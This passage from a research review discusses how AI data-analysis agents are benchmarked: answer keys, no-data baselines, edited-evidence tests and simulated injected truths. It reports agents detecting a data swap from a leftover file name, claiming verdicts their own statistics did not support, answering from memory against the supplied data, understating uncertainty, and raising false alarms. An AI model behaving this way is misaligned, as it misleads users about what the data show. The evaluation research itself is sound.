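The simplest remedy is to prescribe more of the analysis, as in BixBench3, but then the task no longer tests whether an agent can choose a method. A less restrictive option is to specify only the estimand. "Without adjusting for grade" would have settled glioma_02, and "number of shares" would have settled the hypothesis about volume. This is not always enough, since Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand and still got conflicting conclusions. Detailed instructions can help more. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

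Builders can also accept several analyses. For *BLADE* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues recruited 11 experts to analyse 12 datasets, each with a research question, including the one about red cards. The experts worked independently and recorded every decision, and GPT-4 proposed further options. The experts then judged whether each other's decisions and the model's were justified. They agreed on 75% of their colleagues' data transformations, such as calculating body mass index from height and weight, and on 80% of their colleagues' variables. They agreed on only 27% of the transformations and 13% of the variables that GPT-4 proposed. After a group discussion, 536 decisions went into the answer key.

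BLADE grades an agent on how well its decisions match this collection, so there is no single correct p-value. One drawback is the expert time this takes, with almost one expert for every dataset. The grading is also no longer fully mechanical. A program can compare the columns an agent produces, but Gu and colleagues use a language model to judge whether "player physicality" and "how physically imposing the player is" mean the same thing.

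Any list of accepted decisions will also be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the analyses in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* did not fit its fixed list of categories. Approving decisions one at a time can also let through a poor combination of two sensible decisions. For example, dividing heart volume by body size and then adjusting for height may correct for the same thing twice. If an answer key accepts conflicting conclusions, it has to tie each one to its method, since otherwise any guess would be marked correct. "Volume rose", for instance, should pass only if the agent measured volume in dollars.

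Another option is to check whether the answer key holds under reasonable changes to the analysis. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) took two main results from each of 40 published studies and derived them again from the data. It then tested each result with a different sample, a different method and a different definition of the measurement, for a total of eight checks per study and 320 overall. The checks were meant to confirm that the data contained something to discover. The benchmark grades agents with a 29-item rubric instead of comparing their conclusions with a key.

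Builders of ordinary answer keys could use the same checks to find labels that depend on one choice. In VERITAS, trying a different definition would have shown that the label for the hypothesis about 10 mL of enhancing tumour is one of these, since the link with survival holds for exact volumes. Dropping every such question would make the key more reliable but the benchmark easier, because almost any sensible analysis would get the remaining questions right. Keeping these questions with a label such as "depends on the analysis" would preserve the harder cases. Agents might do badly on them, since the four tested on *TruthInsightBench* earned only one or two of 15 points for checking the robustness of their own claims.

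The most thorough remedy is to report the whole distribution of results across the defensible analyses. Gao and Xiao built a second system for this. One agent lists the possible analysis choices, and another rates their validity before seeing any estimates. A third runs the combinations of valid choices, and a fourth reviews the code. The system produced 1,755 estimates for ten published papers, at $28 to $96 per paper. For two papers, none of the analyses gave a significant result in the published direction. The highest share of analyses that did so for any main result was 78%.

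At that price, a benchmark builder could do the same for each hypothesis. The figure "78% of analyses" depends on which choices the agents list, and ten nearly identical analyses count ten times, so it doesn't mean a 78% chance that the claim is true. Gao and Xiao acknowledge both limits and warn against treating their results as automated verdicts. Builders would also need a rule for grading an agent that ran only one of the analyses.

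For most hypotheses, stating the estimand and then checking whether the label holds under a few changes to the analysis seems to give the most benefit for the effort. Neither step requires a large panel of experts, and together they would have revealed the problems with both glioma_02 and the hypothesis about 10 mL.

### Why agreement does not settle the question

Suppose that all 16 analyses of the HCM hypothesis gave the same verdict. This would still be a result about 60 people in Dijon. Each analyst's estimate is roughly a sum of four parts:

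estimate = population value + bias + sampling error + effect of the analyst's choices

Bias here means errors from selection and measurement that are already in the data. Only the error from analysis choices differs between analysts, so averaging thousands of analyses can at most remove that error. With 30 patients and 30 controls, the standard error of the difference is about 0.26 standard deviations. If a thousand analysts all found a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.2 to 0.8. If the hospital had scanned an unusual group of patients, the analysts would all be wrong in the same direction.

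AI analysts can also agree because they share habits. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment estimated change by fitting a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in the original study used a method that no agent chose. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged the use of trend lines. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex, 34 of them measured volume in shares, and the range of the middle half of estimates fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. Someone who read only those 35 reports might never learn that the dollar value of trading had risen.

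Reading other agents' reviews and reports did not make the agents' agreement more trustworthy. After the Claude agents received written reviews from other agents, 42% changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five highest-rated reports. Estimates moved much closer together among agents that adopted the same measure, apparently because the agents imitated the reports. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

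## Does a correct answer show that the agent used the data?

An agent can know without any scans that DCM patients have a low LVEF, because this is in cardiology textbooks. If it answers yes, it gets the point in VERITAS whether it measured LVEF in 60 hearts or recalled the definition of DCM.

An agent that only recalled textbook answers would match this benchmark's key on the 32 supported positive controls and the ten reversed ones, so it would score at least 71% on the 59 testable hypotheses. The local team of models scored 71% by majority vote, and the frontier team scored ten points higher.

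The same habit loses points where the dataset departs from the textbook, as it does for the five positive controls marked as refuted in the key. Those five are therefore more informative than the others about how an agent reached its answers. The frontier team's majority verdict was not "yes" on any of them, so the team was evidently not just repeating the textbook. This is modest evidence, though, because a botched analysis also tends to find nothing significant and lead to a "no".

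Zhang and Li use "evidence grounding" to mean that an answer changes when the evidence in the supplied data changes.

### Correct verdicts without valid statistics

The hardest tier of VERITAS has five hypotheses, all about brain tumours, that need statistical models with several variables. One concerns the link between MGMT methylation and survival. Stoffl and colleagues compared their teams with AI models working alone. Those AI models gave up to 92% correct verdicts on this tier, but the statistics they calculated led to the right label in 0% of runs.

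All five hypotheses are positive controls, so a model that always answered yes would probably have scored 100%. Stoffl and colleagues conclude that the single models guessed correctly without valid statistical backing. Some of the zeros may come from code that crashed or left out a required number, but even in those runs no valid analysis supported the verdict. The VERITAS teams did better. The frontier team had the right label in 16% of runs and the local team in 30%, so most of their runs on this tier still lacked sound statistics.

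The problem extends beyond the five hypotheses to the full brain tumour set, where the frontier team's verdicts were right 83.2% of the time but the labels derived from its statistics were right 50.7% of the time. Single models that wrote one script and never revised it also overclaimed, giving "yes" verdicts that their own statistics did not support, at rates of 35% to 65%.

Stoffl and colleagues also report an "evidence grounding rate", but they use the term differently, to mean the share of runs that report the test, the sample sizes, the effect size and the p-value. The rate was 86.6% for the frontier team. Reporting these details lets a reader check the run, but an agent can report all four and still take its verdict from memory.

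### Asking the question without the files

A simple way to look for recall is a no-data baseline, in which the agent gets the question but not the data. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three data-analysis benchmarks. Without the data, accuracy dropped by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData.

Some of these questions can be answered with little or no data. One asks whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical, which is clear from the name. Another asks whether more migraine patients were free of pain 24 hours after real acupuncture or after a sham treatment. The agent searched for the data file, found none, and recalled the trial from a statistics textbook. It typed the figures into its code (10 of 43 patients against 2 of 46), calculated 23.26% and 4.35%, and gave the right answer. Someone who skimmed the code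 would see a valid comparison of two percentages and could miss that the figures came from memory.

Nie and colleagues then gave each task to five leading models without the files and dropped it if at least three of them answered correctly. On QRData this lowered the models' scores by up to about 21%. The filter is sensible and easy to run, but it removes questions whose key agrees with common knowledge, so the remaining ones will more often have a surprising key. Some surprising keys reflect real findings, but others come from an unusual sample or a mistake by the builders.

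A model answering from memory can match very little of some answer keys. *GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested agents on 1,384 problems that require identifying the genes associated with a trait in particular datasets. Without data, OpenAI's o3 scored 5.13% on F1, a measure of overlap with the answer key. The paper's own agent system scored 60.48% with the data, and human experts scored 71.63%.

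A high score on that benchmark is good evidence that the agent analyzed the data. But o3 can presumably name a fair number of the genes that matter in common diseases, and its lists still had little in common with the answer key. The key depends heavily on the chosen datasets and on a regression method that keeps only a small set of genes. An answer that nobody could recall may hold only for that dataset and method, so a key can test data use better and still be further from the truth about patients.

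### Editing the evidence

A no-data baseline shows that an agent could have answered from memory, but not that it did so when it had the files. To find out, Zhang and Li edited the files and ran the same agents again.

They began with BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions drawn from published single-cell studies, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. The supplied data could decide 22 of the questions, and they kept the 18 whose answer key the data supported. Of the four they dropped, one had a tie between two cell types and another depended on a gene missing from the files.

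One of the 18 questions asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the key is PECAM1. Zhang and Li fixed a reference statistic in advance: a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. The option with the highest value is the answer that the data support. They then made three versions of the file:

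- **Evidence preserved.** They shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. The statistic still favours PECAM1.
- **Evidence withdrawn.** They deleted PECAM1, so nobody can calculate the statistic for it.
- **Evidence reversed.** They swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell. The statistic now favours PAX7.

They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm each edit. They also rewrote all files, including the originals, with the same program, because an agent in an early trial had used a file name left inside a compressed file to detect a swap.

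Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that meet three conditions:

1. On the original data, the answer matches the key.
2. On the withdrawn version, the agent changes its answer or states that the data cannot decide the question.
3. On the reversed version, the agent gives the answer that the edited data support.

All 16 runs on the hamstring question were correct on the original file, but only three met all the conditions. Those three, by Claude Haiku 4.5, reported that the evidence was missing when PECAM1 was deleted and switched to PAX7 when the values were swapped. Two runs still answered PECAM1 after the deletion but switched to PAX7 after the swap. The other eleven answered PECAM1 every time. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was not in the file and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

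### How often the agents followed the data

Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Harmless edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the same file did, so chance variation does not explain the gap.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
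|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku, the least accurate model, has the highest grounded accuracy. This ranking is uncertain because it is based on 18 questions, and part of Haiku's lead comes from cases where it changed its answer after data was withdrawn but didn't mention that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to state that data was missing, every agent's grounded accuracy fell to between 17% and 28%.

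The 41% probably understates how much the agents used the data, because of the second condition. An agent that must pick one of four genes, and finds that three are barely expressed in endothelial cells, has some reason to pick the fourth, which is a weak use of the data. Zhang and Li tested this by adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The Claude models chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn evidence and never on intact data. On withdrawn evidence, the share of credit they earned for the original key fell from 77% to 31%. Much of the agents' apparent insensitivity to missing evidence therefore came from the answer format.

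Reversed evidence is a cleaner test because the edited file supports one of the options. The Claude models chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

Gene names seem to be a large part of the reason. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, both in the files and in the text. Without data, the Claude models' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, so the models could still do the analysis. With the codes, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

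Agents followed 62% of the reversals where their no-data answer had been right and 57% where it had been wrong. This result fits the explanation less well, because if prior knowledge competes with the data, agents should follow reversals less often on questions they can answer without data. The codes also remove useful context along with the cues for recall, so competition from prior knowledge is a likely cause but may not be the only one.

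Zhang and Li also used four genetics problems from GeneBench-Pro. The data are simulated, so there was little for the agents to recall. Opus passed only 42% of its attempts, Sonnet 17% and Haiku none, but their answers did respond to the data. One problem asks how much the strength of a contact between two stretches of DNA differs between cases and controls. When Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, the true difference changed from 2.40 to −2.40 and Opus's estimate changed from 1.87 to −1.87. Both estimates were outside the tolerance and scored zero, even though Opus had used the data. So whether an answer is correct doesn't show whether the agent used the data.

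### Why a single run cannot prove grounding

Zhang and Li prove that no grader can establish grounding from a run on the original data alone. Two agents could write the same code, see the same output and give the same answer on the original file, yet only the first, which is grounded, would switch its answer on the reversed file. A grader who sees only the original run has the same record for both agents and must give them the same score.

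No record of the agent's work, however detailed, can prove that its answer was grounded in the data, because grounding depends on what the agent would have done with other data. A record can still rule grounding out if it shows that the agent never opened the file, and a record of careful analysis is some evidence of grounding.

In practice, the answer key easily misleads graders who read the record. Zhang and Li had a language model score runs on reversed evidence while looking at the original key. Given one run that followed the data and one that did not, the model gave the higher score to the run that followed the data only 12% of the time. This rose to 83% when they told the model that matching the key was not enough. The benchmark's own score was higher for the run that followed the data 11% of the time.

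### Data with every relation broken

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* tests whether an agent's answers are grounded in the data, without having to know which answer an edited file supports. The team independently shuffled every column in 11 datasets from the BLADE benchmark, each paired with a yes-or-no question. Shuffling keeps the values but destroys all relations between columns, so a sound analysis should find none. OpenAI's Codex agent analysed each dataset 100 times in its original form and 100 times shuffled, and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

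A dataset passes the first check if the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. It passes the second if the answers on real and shuffled data overlap by less than 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the first.

Failing both is not necessarily a fault in the agent. On those five datasets it mostly answered no, which may well be correct. The doubtful case is whether smaller classes go with better school results. The agent leaned towards yes, with an average of 56, but its answers varied so much that they overlapped with those on shuffled data by 0.28.

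The results are fairly reassuring for "yes" answers. The red-card study is well known and may have been in the model's training data, but the agent's average answer was 64 on the real data and 23 on the shuffled data. An agent that repeated the published finding would have said yes to both. However, shuffling is an easier test than reversing the effect, because the agent only has to notice that the effect is absent, not accept the opposite of what it expects.

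The method is of little use for checking "no" answers, because an agent that analysed the data and found nothing would give similar answers on real and shuffled data, and so would an agent that always says no. An agent whose answers depend on the data may also misinterpret them. In some runs the agent reported a strong relation in shuffled data, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

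### When the name is worth more than the evidence

*Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026) found that the name in the question helped the agent predict the answer more than all the evidence supplied with it. Each of the 286 tasks names a disease and a gene that a drug acts on, and supplies a dossier of genetic evidence. The agent has to predict whether drug development for that pair got beyond Phase II, the middle stage of testing in patients.

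| What Claude Opus 5 received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| names and dossier | 78.3% |
| dossier with the names hidden | 53.1% |
| names without the dossier | 83.6% |

Always giving the more common answer would have scored 52.1%, so hiding the names removed nearly all of the agent's advantage. Brilli and Georgila then asked the model to recall each pair's record instead of making a prediction. Where it gave an answer, that answer agreed with its earlier prediction 93.7% of the time. Its estimates of how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair also had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the actual numbers, which biological reasoning would not reveal.

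A simple statistical model trained on the genetic evidence scored 49.5% on these pairs, so the dossier contained almost nothing to reason from, and the agent was only partly at fault. Names matter much less when the supplied text contains the answer. On 96 questions about scientific papers, the language model was right 99.0% of the time with the relevant passage, whether or not the names were hidden. With the passage fully blacked out, it scored 53.1% with names and 39.6% without.

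Brilli and Georgila also warn against reading too much into tests that delete the evidence, because deletion also shortens the prompt and changes its layout. In their study, another pair's dossier also lowered accuracy compared with no dossier, so the content may not have caused the difference. The same caution applies to no-data baselines. Swapping two genes inside a file avoids this problem because it changes only the evidence.

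### Should an agent believe one odd dataset?

A good scientist does not abandon well-established knowledge because of one strange dataset. In one reversed dataset, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, from the rods to the cones. Claude Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in cones, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods "from known biology". It was right to suspect the column. Its answer is ungrounded by the definition above, but many biologists would have given the same one.

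Bayes' rule shows how prior knowledge and data should combine:

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the data if it is false)

Suppose a cardiologist is 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1) that the full left ventricle holds less blood in HCM, and expects a difference of 0.5 standard deviations if there is one. With 30 patients and 30 controls, a study would find no significant reduction 52% of the time if the cardiologist is right and 97.5% of the time if there is no difference. After that result, the odds are 9 × 0.52 ÷ 0.975, or 4.8 to 1. The cardiologist should still be 83% sure of a hypothesis that the answer key lists as "refuted".

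Zhang and Li accept that distrusting odd data can be good practice, but doubt that it explains their results. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in cell-type proportions, only slightly more often (67%). The agents were suspicious only of evidence that contradicted the expected answer.

The last reply is the most persuasive. An analyst who looks for errors only in surprising data will confirm textbook claims too often and rarely discover that they are wrong. The first reply is weaker than it seems, because the agents also had to state whether the data supported their answer, although the benchmark did not grade these statements. Only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the data.

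Keeping prior knowledge out of the first reading of a dataset also helps keep results from different datasets independent. If ten agents analyse ten datasets but each takes its conclusion from the same textbook, readers will see ten apparent confirmations that all come from that textbook.

### Two questions, several keys

Much of this dispute goes away if we ask separately what these data show and what we should believe. For RHO, these data show cones, but we should believe the answer is rods.

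| Key | Question it grades | An agent that relies on recall |
|---|---|---|
| computed from the supplied data (VERITAS, P-Bench) | What do these data show under the chosen analysis? | scores only where the data agree with the literature |
| published conclusion (BAISBench) | What did the paper conclude? | scores even where the data do not support the paper |
| statistic on a reversed file (Zhang and Li) | What does this edited file show? | fails, as intended |
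| recorded outcome (Brilli and Georgila) | What happened to these drugs? | scores if it knows the record |

These keys don't measure whether we should believe an answer, since that also depends on evidence outside the files. This is often unclear from the wording of the tasks. The hamstring question, for example, is about which gene researchers used to identify the cells, and editing a file can't change that. An agent that answers PECAM1 after the swap has therefore described the study correctly, even though its answer doesn't match the edited file.

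Asking agents for two answers, one about the supplied data and one about the world, would help with these questions too. Sonnet's report on the reversed eye data already contained both. It gave RHO's activity as about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, which was correct for that file, and then explained why those numbers were suspect.

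## Can simulated data supply a truth that is known in advance?

Nobody can look up how much blood the full left ventricle holds in the average HCM patient, but an evaluator who simulates the data can choose the true value, called the injected truth. The evaluator then generates measurements from that value, shows the agent only the measurements, and grades how close the agent's estimate comes to the injected truth.

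Suppose a builder simulates a population in which the ventricle is 0.5 standard deviations smaller on average in HCM patients than in controls, and draws 30 people from each group. The hypothesis that HCM patients have smaller ventricles is true of the population even if these 60 people show no significant difference. The builder can also set the difference to zero, so that "no effect" is true of the population.

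Grading a yes-or-no verdict against the injected truth would still be unfair, because even a flawless analysis often misses such a difference in samples this small. Evaluators can instead ask for an estimate with a stated uncertainty, which can be accurate even for a small sample, and repeat the test on many simulated datasets.

### How HEP-Ex-Bench works

Particle physicists already test their analyses this way. Before they look at the real data, they add an artificial signal to simulated data and check that the analysis recovers it. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns this practice into a benchmark for AI agents, using simulated particle collisions from CMS, one of the large detectors at the CERN laboratory. Two of the four tasks are to measure properties of the Higgs boson, such as its mass. The other two are to calibrate the detector's measurements of electrons and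 muons, and of jets, which are sprays of particles.

Each task has four steps:

1. The agent receives one public dataset and a simulation of the detector at its standard settings. It has up to 7.5 hours and can look up methods on the web.
2. It delivers a program that carries out the whole analysis, and the evaluators freeze this program.
3. The evaluators run the program offline on 10 to 40 hidden datasets, which they call sealed worlds. These differ in their true values and in how the detector behaves. Some contain no Higgs bosons at all.
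4. A grading program compares the results with the injected truths, and with the results of an expert analysis of the same datasets.

On each dataset, the basic penalty is:

penalty = ln(σ / σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1), where z = (x − t) / σ

Here x is the agent's estimate, σ is the uncertainty it states, t is the injected truth and σ_ref is the expert's uncertainty. The quantity z, which physicists call the pull, is the error in units of the stated uncertainty. If the agent is as precise as the expert, the logarithm is zero. The penalty is then 0 for a pull of 1, ½(4 − 1) = 1.5 for a pull of 2, and ½(9 − 1) = 4 for a pull of 3.

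The average penalty is lowest when an agent states its uncertainty accurately. If it halves σ without measuring any better, the first term falls by 0.69, but its pulls double, so the average squared pull rises from 1 to 4 and the second term rises by 1.5. If it doubles σ instead, the first term rises by 0.69 and the second falls by only 0.375.

The formula penalises memorised answers especially heavily. The real Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV (GeV is the unit physicists use for particle masses). Suppose an agent always reports 125 ± 0.2 GeV, roughly the precision that CMS's published measurement implies for a dataset of this size. If the injected mass is 115 GeV, the pull is 50 and the penalty is about 1,250, compared with about 4.5 for a program that returns no answer.

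But if the injected mass happens to be 125 GeV, the memorised answer has a pull of zero and a penalty of −0.5, which beats the expert's average. A benchmark with one realistic dataset would therefore reward recall. Novák and colleagues submitted a fake analysis that reported a remembered value on every dataset, and it got less than 1% of the expert's score.

### Why one hidden dataset is not enough

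An agent can also fit its analysis too closely to the public dataset. If the detector behaves normally in that dataset, a program can skip calibrating electrons and muons and still get the right Higgs mass. The same program gets the mass wrong on a hidden dataset where the detector reads the particles' momenta slightly too high. When Novák and colleagues removed this calibration from the expert analysis, its score fell to 4% of the original.

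Using many datasets also makes it less likely that a bad analysis will beat a good one by luck. In a simplified simulation of seven kinds of bad analysis, a bad analysis beat the expert's in up to 35% of trials with one dataset. With ten datasets this happened in about 3% of trials or fewer, and with twenty in under 0.5%.

A small bias is harder to catch, because on any single dataset it looks like bad luck. Suppose an analysis always overestimates the mass by half its stated uncertainty. Combining the results from 40 datasets makes the uncertainty √40, or 6.3, times smaller, while the bias stays the same size. The bias is now 3.2 times the uncertainty and clearly visible. The score therefore includes an extra term for shared bias:

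shared-bias penalty = (z*² − 1) / 2N

N is the number of datasets and z* is the pull of the combined result. In this example z*² averages 11, so the extra penalty is 10/80, or 0.125. The bias already adds 0.125 to the average penalty on the individual datasets, so the extra penalty doubles the total penalty from the bias.

The final score is e raised to the power of minus twice the total penalty. An honest analysis with an uncertainty 41% larger than the expert's has a penalty of 0.35 and scores 50%, because the expert could reach the same precision with half the data. The total also includes smaller penalties, such as one for a statistical model that fits the data badly.

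Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert's score on average, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. Results varied widely between attempts. On the Higgs mass task, Opus averaged 49%, but its best attempt scored 89%. The agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them. An answer key with one correct number and a fixed tolerance would not reveal this fault.

### Simulated data with a dataset-level key

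Some builders simulate the data but still take the answer key from the resulting sample. Miao and colleagues did this for the synthetic tasks used to train Fisher-R1, as did Li and Ho (2026) for 103 problems in genetics and related fields in *GeneBench*. Simulation lets them plant obstacles in the data and check that common mistakes lead to clearly different answers.

One of their problems is about LDL cholesterol, which statins lower. The agent receives simulated records of 520 people invited to a study. It has to find which of 60 genetic variants has the strongest link with LDL, and by how much each copy of that variant raises a person's untreated level. There are three obstacles:

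- Statins have lowered some people's laboratory results. For 100 people the files also give an untreated level, which the agent can use to correct the rest.
- Only 235 people came for the blood test, and people with high cholesterol were more likely to come. The agent has to give more weight to the kinds of people who rarely attended.
- Two variants have faulty data, and the agent has to exclude them.

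In the simulation, each copy of the variant raises LDL by 10.8 mg/dL. But the answer key is 9.96, which the builders got from their own analysis of this dataset. The tolerance is 0.40, so an agent that reported the injected value of 10.8 would fail.

Li and Ho chose this deliberately, because sampling error can make the injected value impossible to recover. The p-value they report implies a standard error of about 1.1. If they simulated the study again, a correct analysis would land within 0.40 of 10.8 less than a third of the time. Their results for alternative analyses show what would happen if the key were the injected value:

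| Analysis | Estimated effect (mg/dL) | Within 0.40 of the key, 9.96? | Within 0.40 of the injected value, 10.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended analysis | 9.96 | yes | no |
| Laboratory results without any correction | 4.56 | no | no |
| Corrected for statins but not for attendance | 8.28 | no | no |
| Rougher cholesterol reading, not corrected for attendance | 10.84 | no | yes |
| Intended analysis without adjusting for age, sex and similar variables | 10.63 | no | yes |

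The intended analysis would fail, and two analyses that Li and Ho count as wrong would get the effect right. For a single dataset with a narrow tolerance, the recoverable estimate is the fairer answer key.

Li and Ho also say that each problem has only one defensible answer, but this is doubtful for the last row. The question includes no instruction to adjust for age or sex, and in the simulation neither is related to the variant that affects LDL, so leaving them out introduces no systematic error. The analysis that leaves them out fails only because chance differences in this sample moved its estimate by 0.67.

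Even so, this key can test whether an agent reasons correctly from the people who attended to all 520 who were invited, which keys computed from real data usually cannot do. The builders can verify the answer because they wrote the rule that decided who attended. The best model in April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, passed 33.2% of its attempts across the benchmark. Models often noticed a problem in the data but did not adjust their analysis. Two months later, Li and Ho published a harder and broader version, *GeneBench-Pro* (2026).

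*DiscoveryBench* (2024) has 903 synthetic tasks that took much less expert work. A language model invented topics, hypotheses and formulas linking the columns of a table. A program then used the formulas to fill in the table, adding noise and missing values. GPT-4 judged whether an agent's hypothesis matched the hidden one. The hidden relations are plausible ones produced by a language model, so another language model might guess them without the data. *DiscoveryBench* tested this only on its 264 tasks from real papers, where Llama 3 scored 11.5 out of 100 without the data and 12.1 with them.

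They take the similar scores on real and synthetic tasks as a sign that the synthetic ones capture the complexity of real work. This is weak evidence, because no system scored above 25 on either kind, and agents may have failed the two kinds for different reasons.

### Letting the agent choose the experiments

A simulator can also produce new data on request, so evaluators can test whether an agent designs good experiments. For *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules, deliberately unlike those on Earth, so textbook knowledge can mislead an agent. The agent gets three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither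 found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics.

A known truth does not guarantee good grading. Language models count the correct rules in the agent's final theory, and people check many of the results. False rules carry no penalty, so an agent that adds two invented rules scores the same as one that reports only what it has established. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and would like to add a penalty. They also report the best of three runs in each world, which hides how often an agent fails.

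Their second task is stricter. The agent adjusts 40 ingredients of an imaginary alloy and receives noisy measurements of its properties, but the final score depends on the simulator's noise-free values. If the agent tries many mixtures and submits the one with the best reading, that reading was probably inflated by chance. The agent can guard against this by measuring its best candidates again.

### The simulator's assumptions become the truth

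The main objection to injected truths is that they are true only of the simulated population. If a builder programs HCM to shrink the ventricle by 0.5 standard deviations, an agent that finds this difference has shown that its method works under the simulation's assumptions, but has revealed nothing about HCM itself. The assumptions may also make the problem easier than a real one. In the LDL example, attendance depends only on recorded variables, such as the cholesterol reading at invitation and the distance to the clinic, so reweighting can correct the bias from who attends. In a real study, people may stay away for reasons nobody recorded, and reweighting would then leave some bias.

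HEP-Ex-Bench uses CMS's simulation software, which tracks every particle through the detector and is more realistic than the faster approximations used in several earlier benchmarks. Novák and colleagues also apply 13 different settings for the detector's behaviour, so an agent cannot rely on a single set of assumptions about it.

This answers much of the objection about the detector, but less of it about the physics of the collisions. In the jet task, six attempts by Gemini 4 Argon scored above the expert analysis. Their corrections for jet energy were about as close to the truth as the expert's, but their stated uncertainties were about half as large. The expert had allowed for errors in the physical models behind the simulation. The hidden datasets contain no such errors, so this caution lowered the expert's score. It might have been justified with real collisions. Novák and colleagues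 suggest adding datasets from other simulation programs, which would test this.

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) makes the weakness of simulators part of the test by giving the agent one that may leave out some of the physics. The agent has to use it to measure how well a material conducts and stores heat. The "real" sample comes from a more detailed simulator that the agent cannot see. In one case, the sample has a glued joint that the agent's simulator lacks. The best fit looks nearly perfect, but the conductivity it gives is 12% too low. The agent can design four more experiments and has to state a 95% range for each property.

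When the agent's simulator left out some real physics, most models' ranges contained the true value in only 20% to 62% of cases. GPT-6 Astra's did in 94% and Claude Fable 5.2's in 99%. Their answers were also precise. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, and its ranges were no wider. Both Astra and Fable chose experiments where the simple simulator is accurate, such as heating the sample gently. This is good evidence that a simulated test can measure whether an agent distrusts its simulator when it should, but the test cannot cover effects that the detailed simulator also leaves out.

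### Planting effects in real data

Another reply to the objection is to start from real data and add only the effect whose size has to be known. A builder could, for example, divide a large collection of healthy hearts at random into two groups and reduce the recorded volumes in one group by 0.5 standard deviations. The average difference would be known, while the outliers, the mix of body sizes and the errors in the outlines would be real. The added effect would still be artificial, since a disease would not shrink every heart by the same amount.

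*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) plants problems in public datasets from eight areas of biology. Of its 203 tasks, 79 test whether an agent notices faulty data and 102 test whether it analyses data properly. In one of the analysis tasks, the agent must find the stretches of DNA that carry a certain chemical mark. The software's default setting suits marks that cover short stretches, but this mark covers long ones. With the default, the program runs without an error message and returns a complete-looking result that underestimates the total marked region.

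Some tasks have the same instructions but no planted defect, to catch agents that always report a problem. The eight models accepted the data in only 19 of 64 such cases. Opus 5 accepted it in five of its eight cases, and GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, in one. Most of the rejections are probably false alarms, but a few could be correct, because real data can contain defects that the builders don't know about.

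In the remaining 22 tasks, the agent is asked to propose a hypothesis from a summary of results. For some of these, Huang and colleagues reversed or resized a well-known link between a gene and a trait, then recalculated the related statistics to match. They first asked each agent what it expected and counted the case only if the evidence contradicted that expectation. Like Zhang and Li's edited files, these cases help show whether an agent is reading the evidence or reciting the literature. Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis in 92.3% of the counted cases, while Astra declined every time.

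There is no single correct hypothesis for a program to match, so a language model grades these answers and the researchers review them. The injected truth in DISCERN is a fact about the files, such as which defect they contain or which link the builders reversed. It does not show whether the biological claims hold in people or cells generally, because nobody knows that for the real part of the data.

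### Which fields have good enough simulators?

A simulator is good enough for an answer key if researchers have checked it against real measurements and its remaining errors are small compared with the effects that the benchmark grades. Particle physics comes closest to this standard because physicists can compare the simulated detector with real decays of well-known particles, such as the Z boson, and correct the differences. Their models of how jets form are less certain, so the expert analysis in HEP-Ex-Bench allowed for errors in them.

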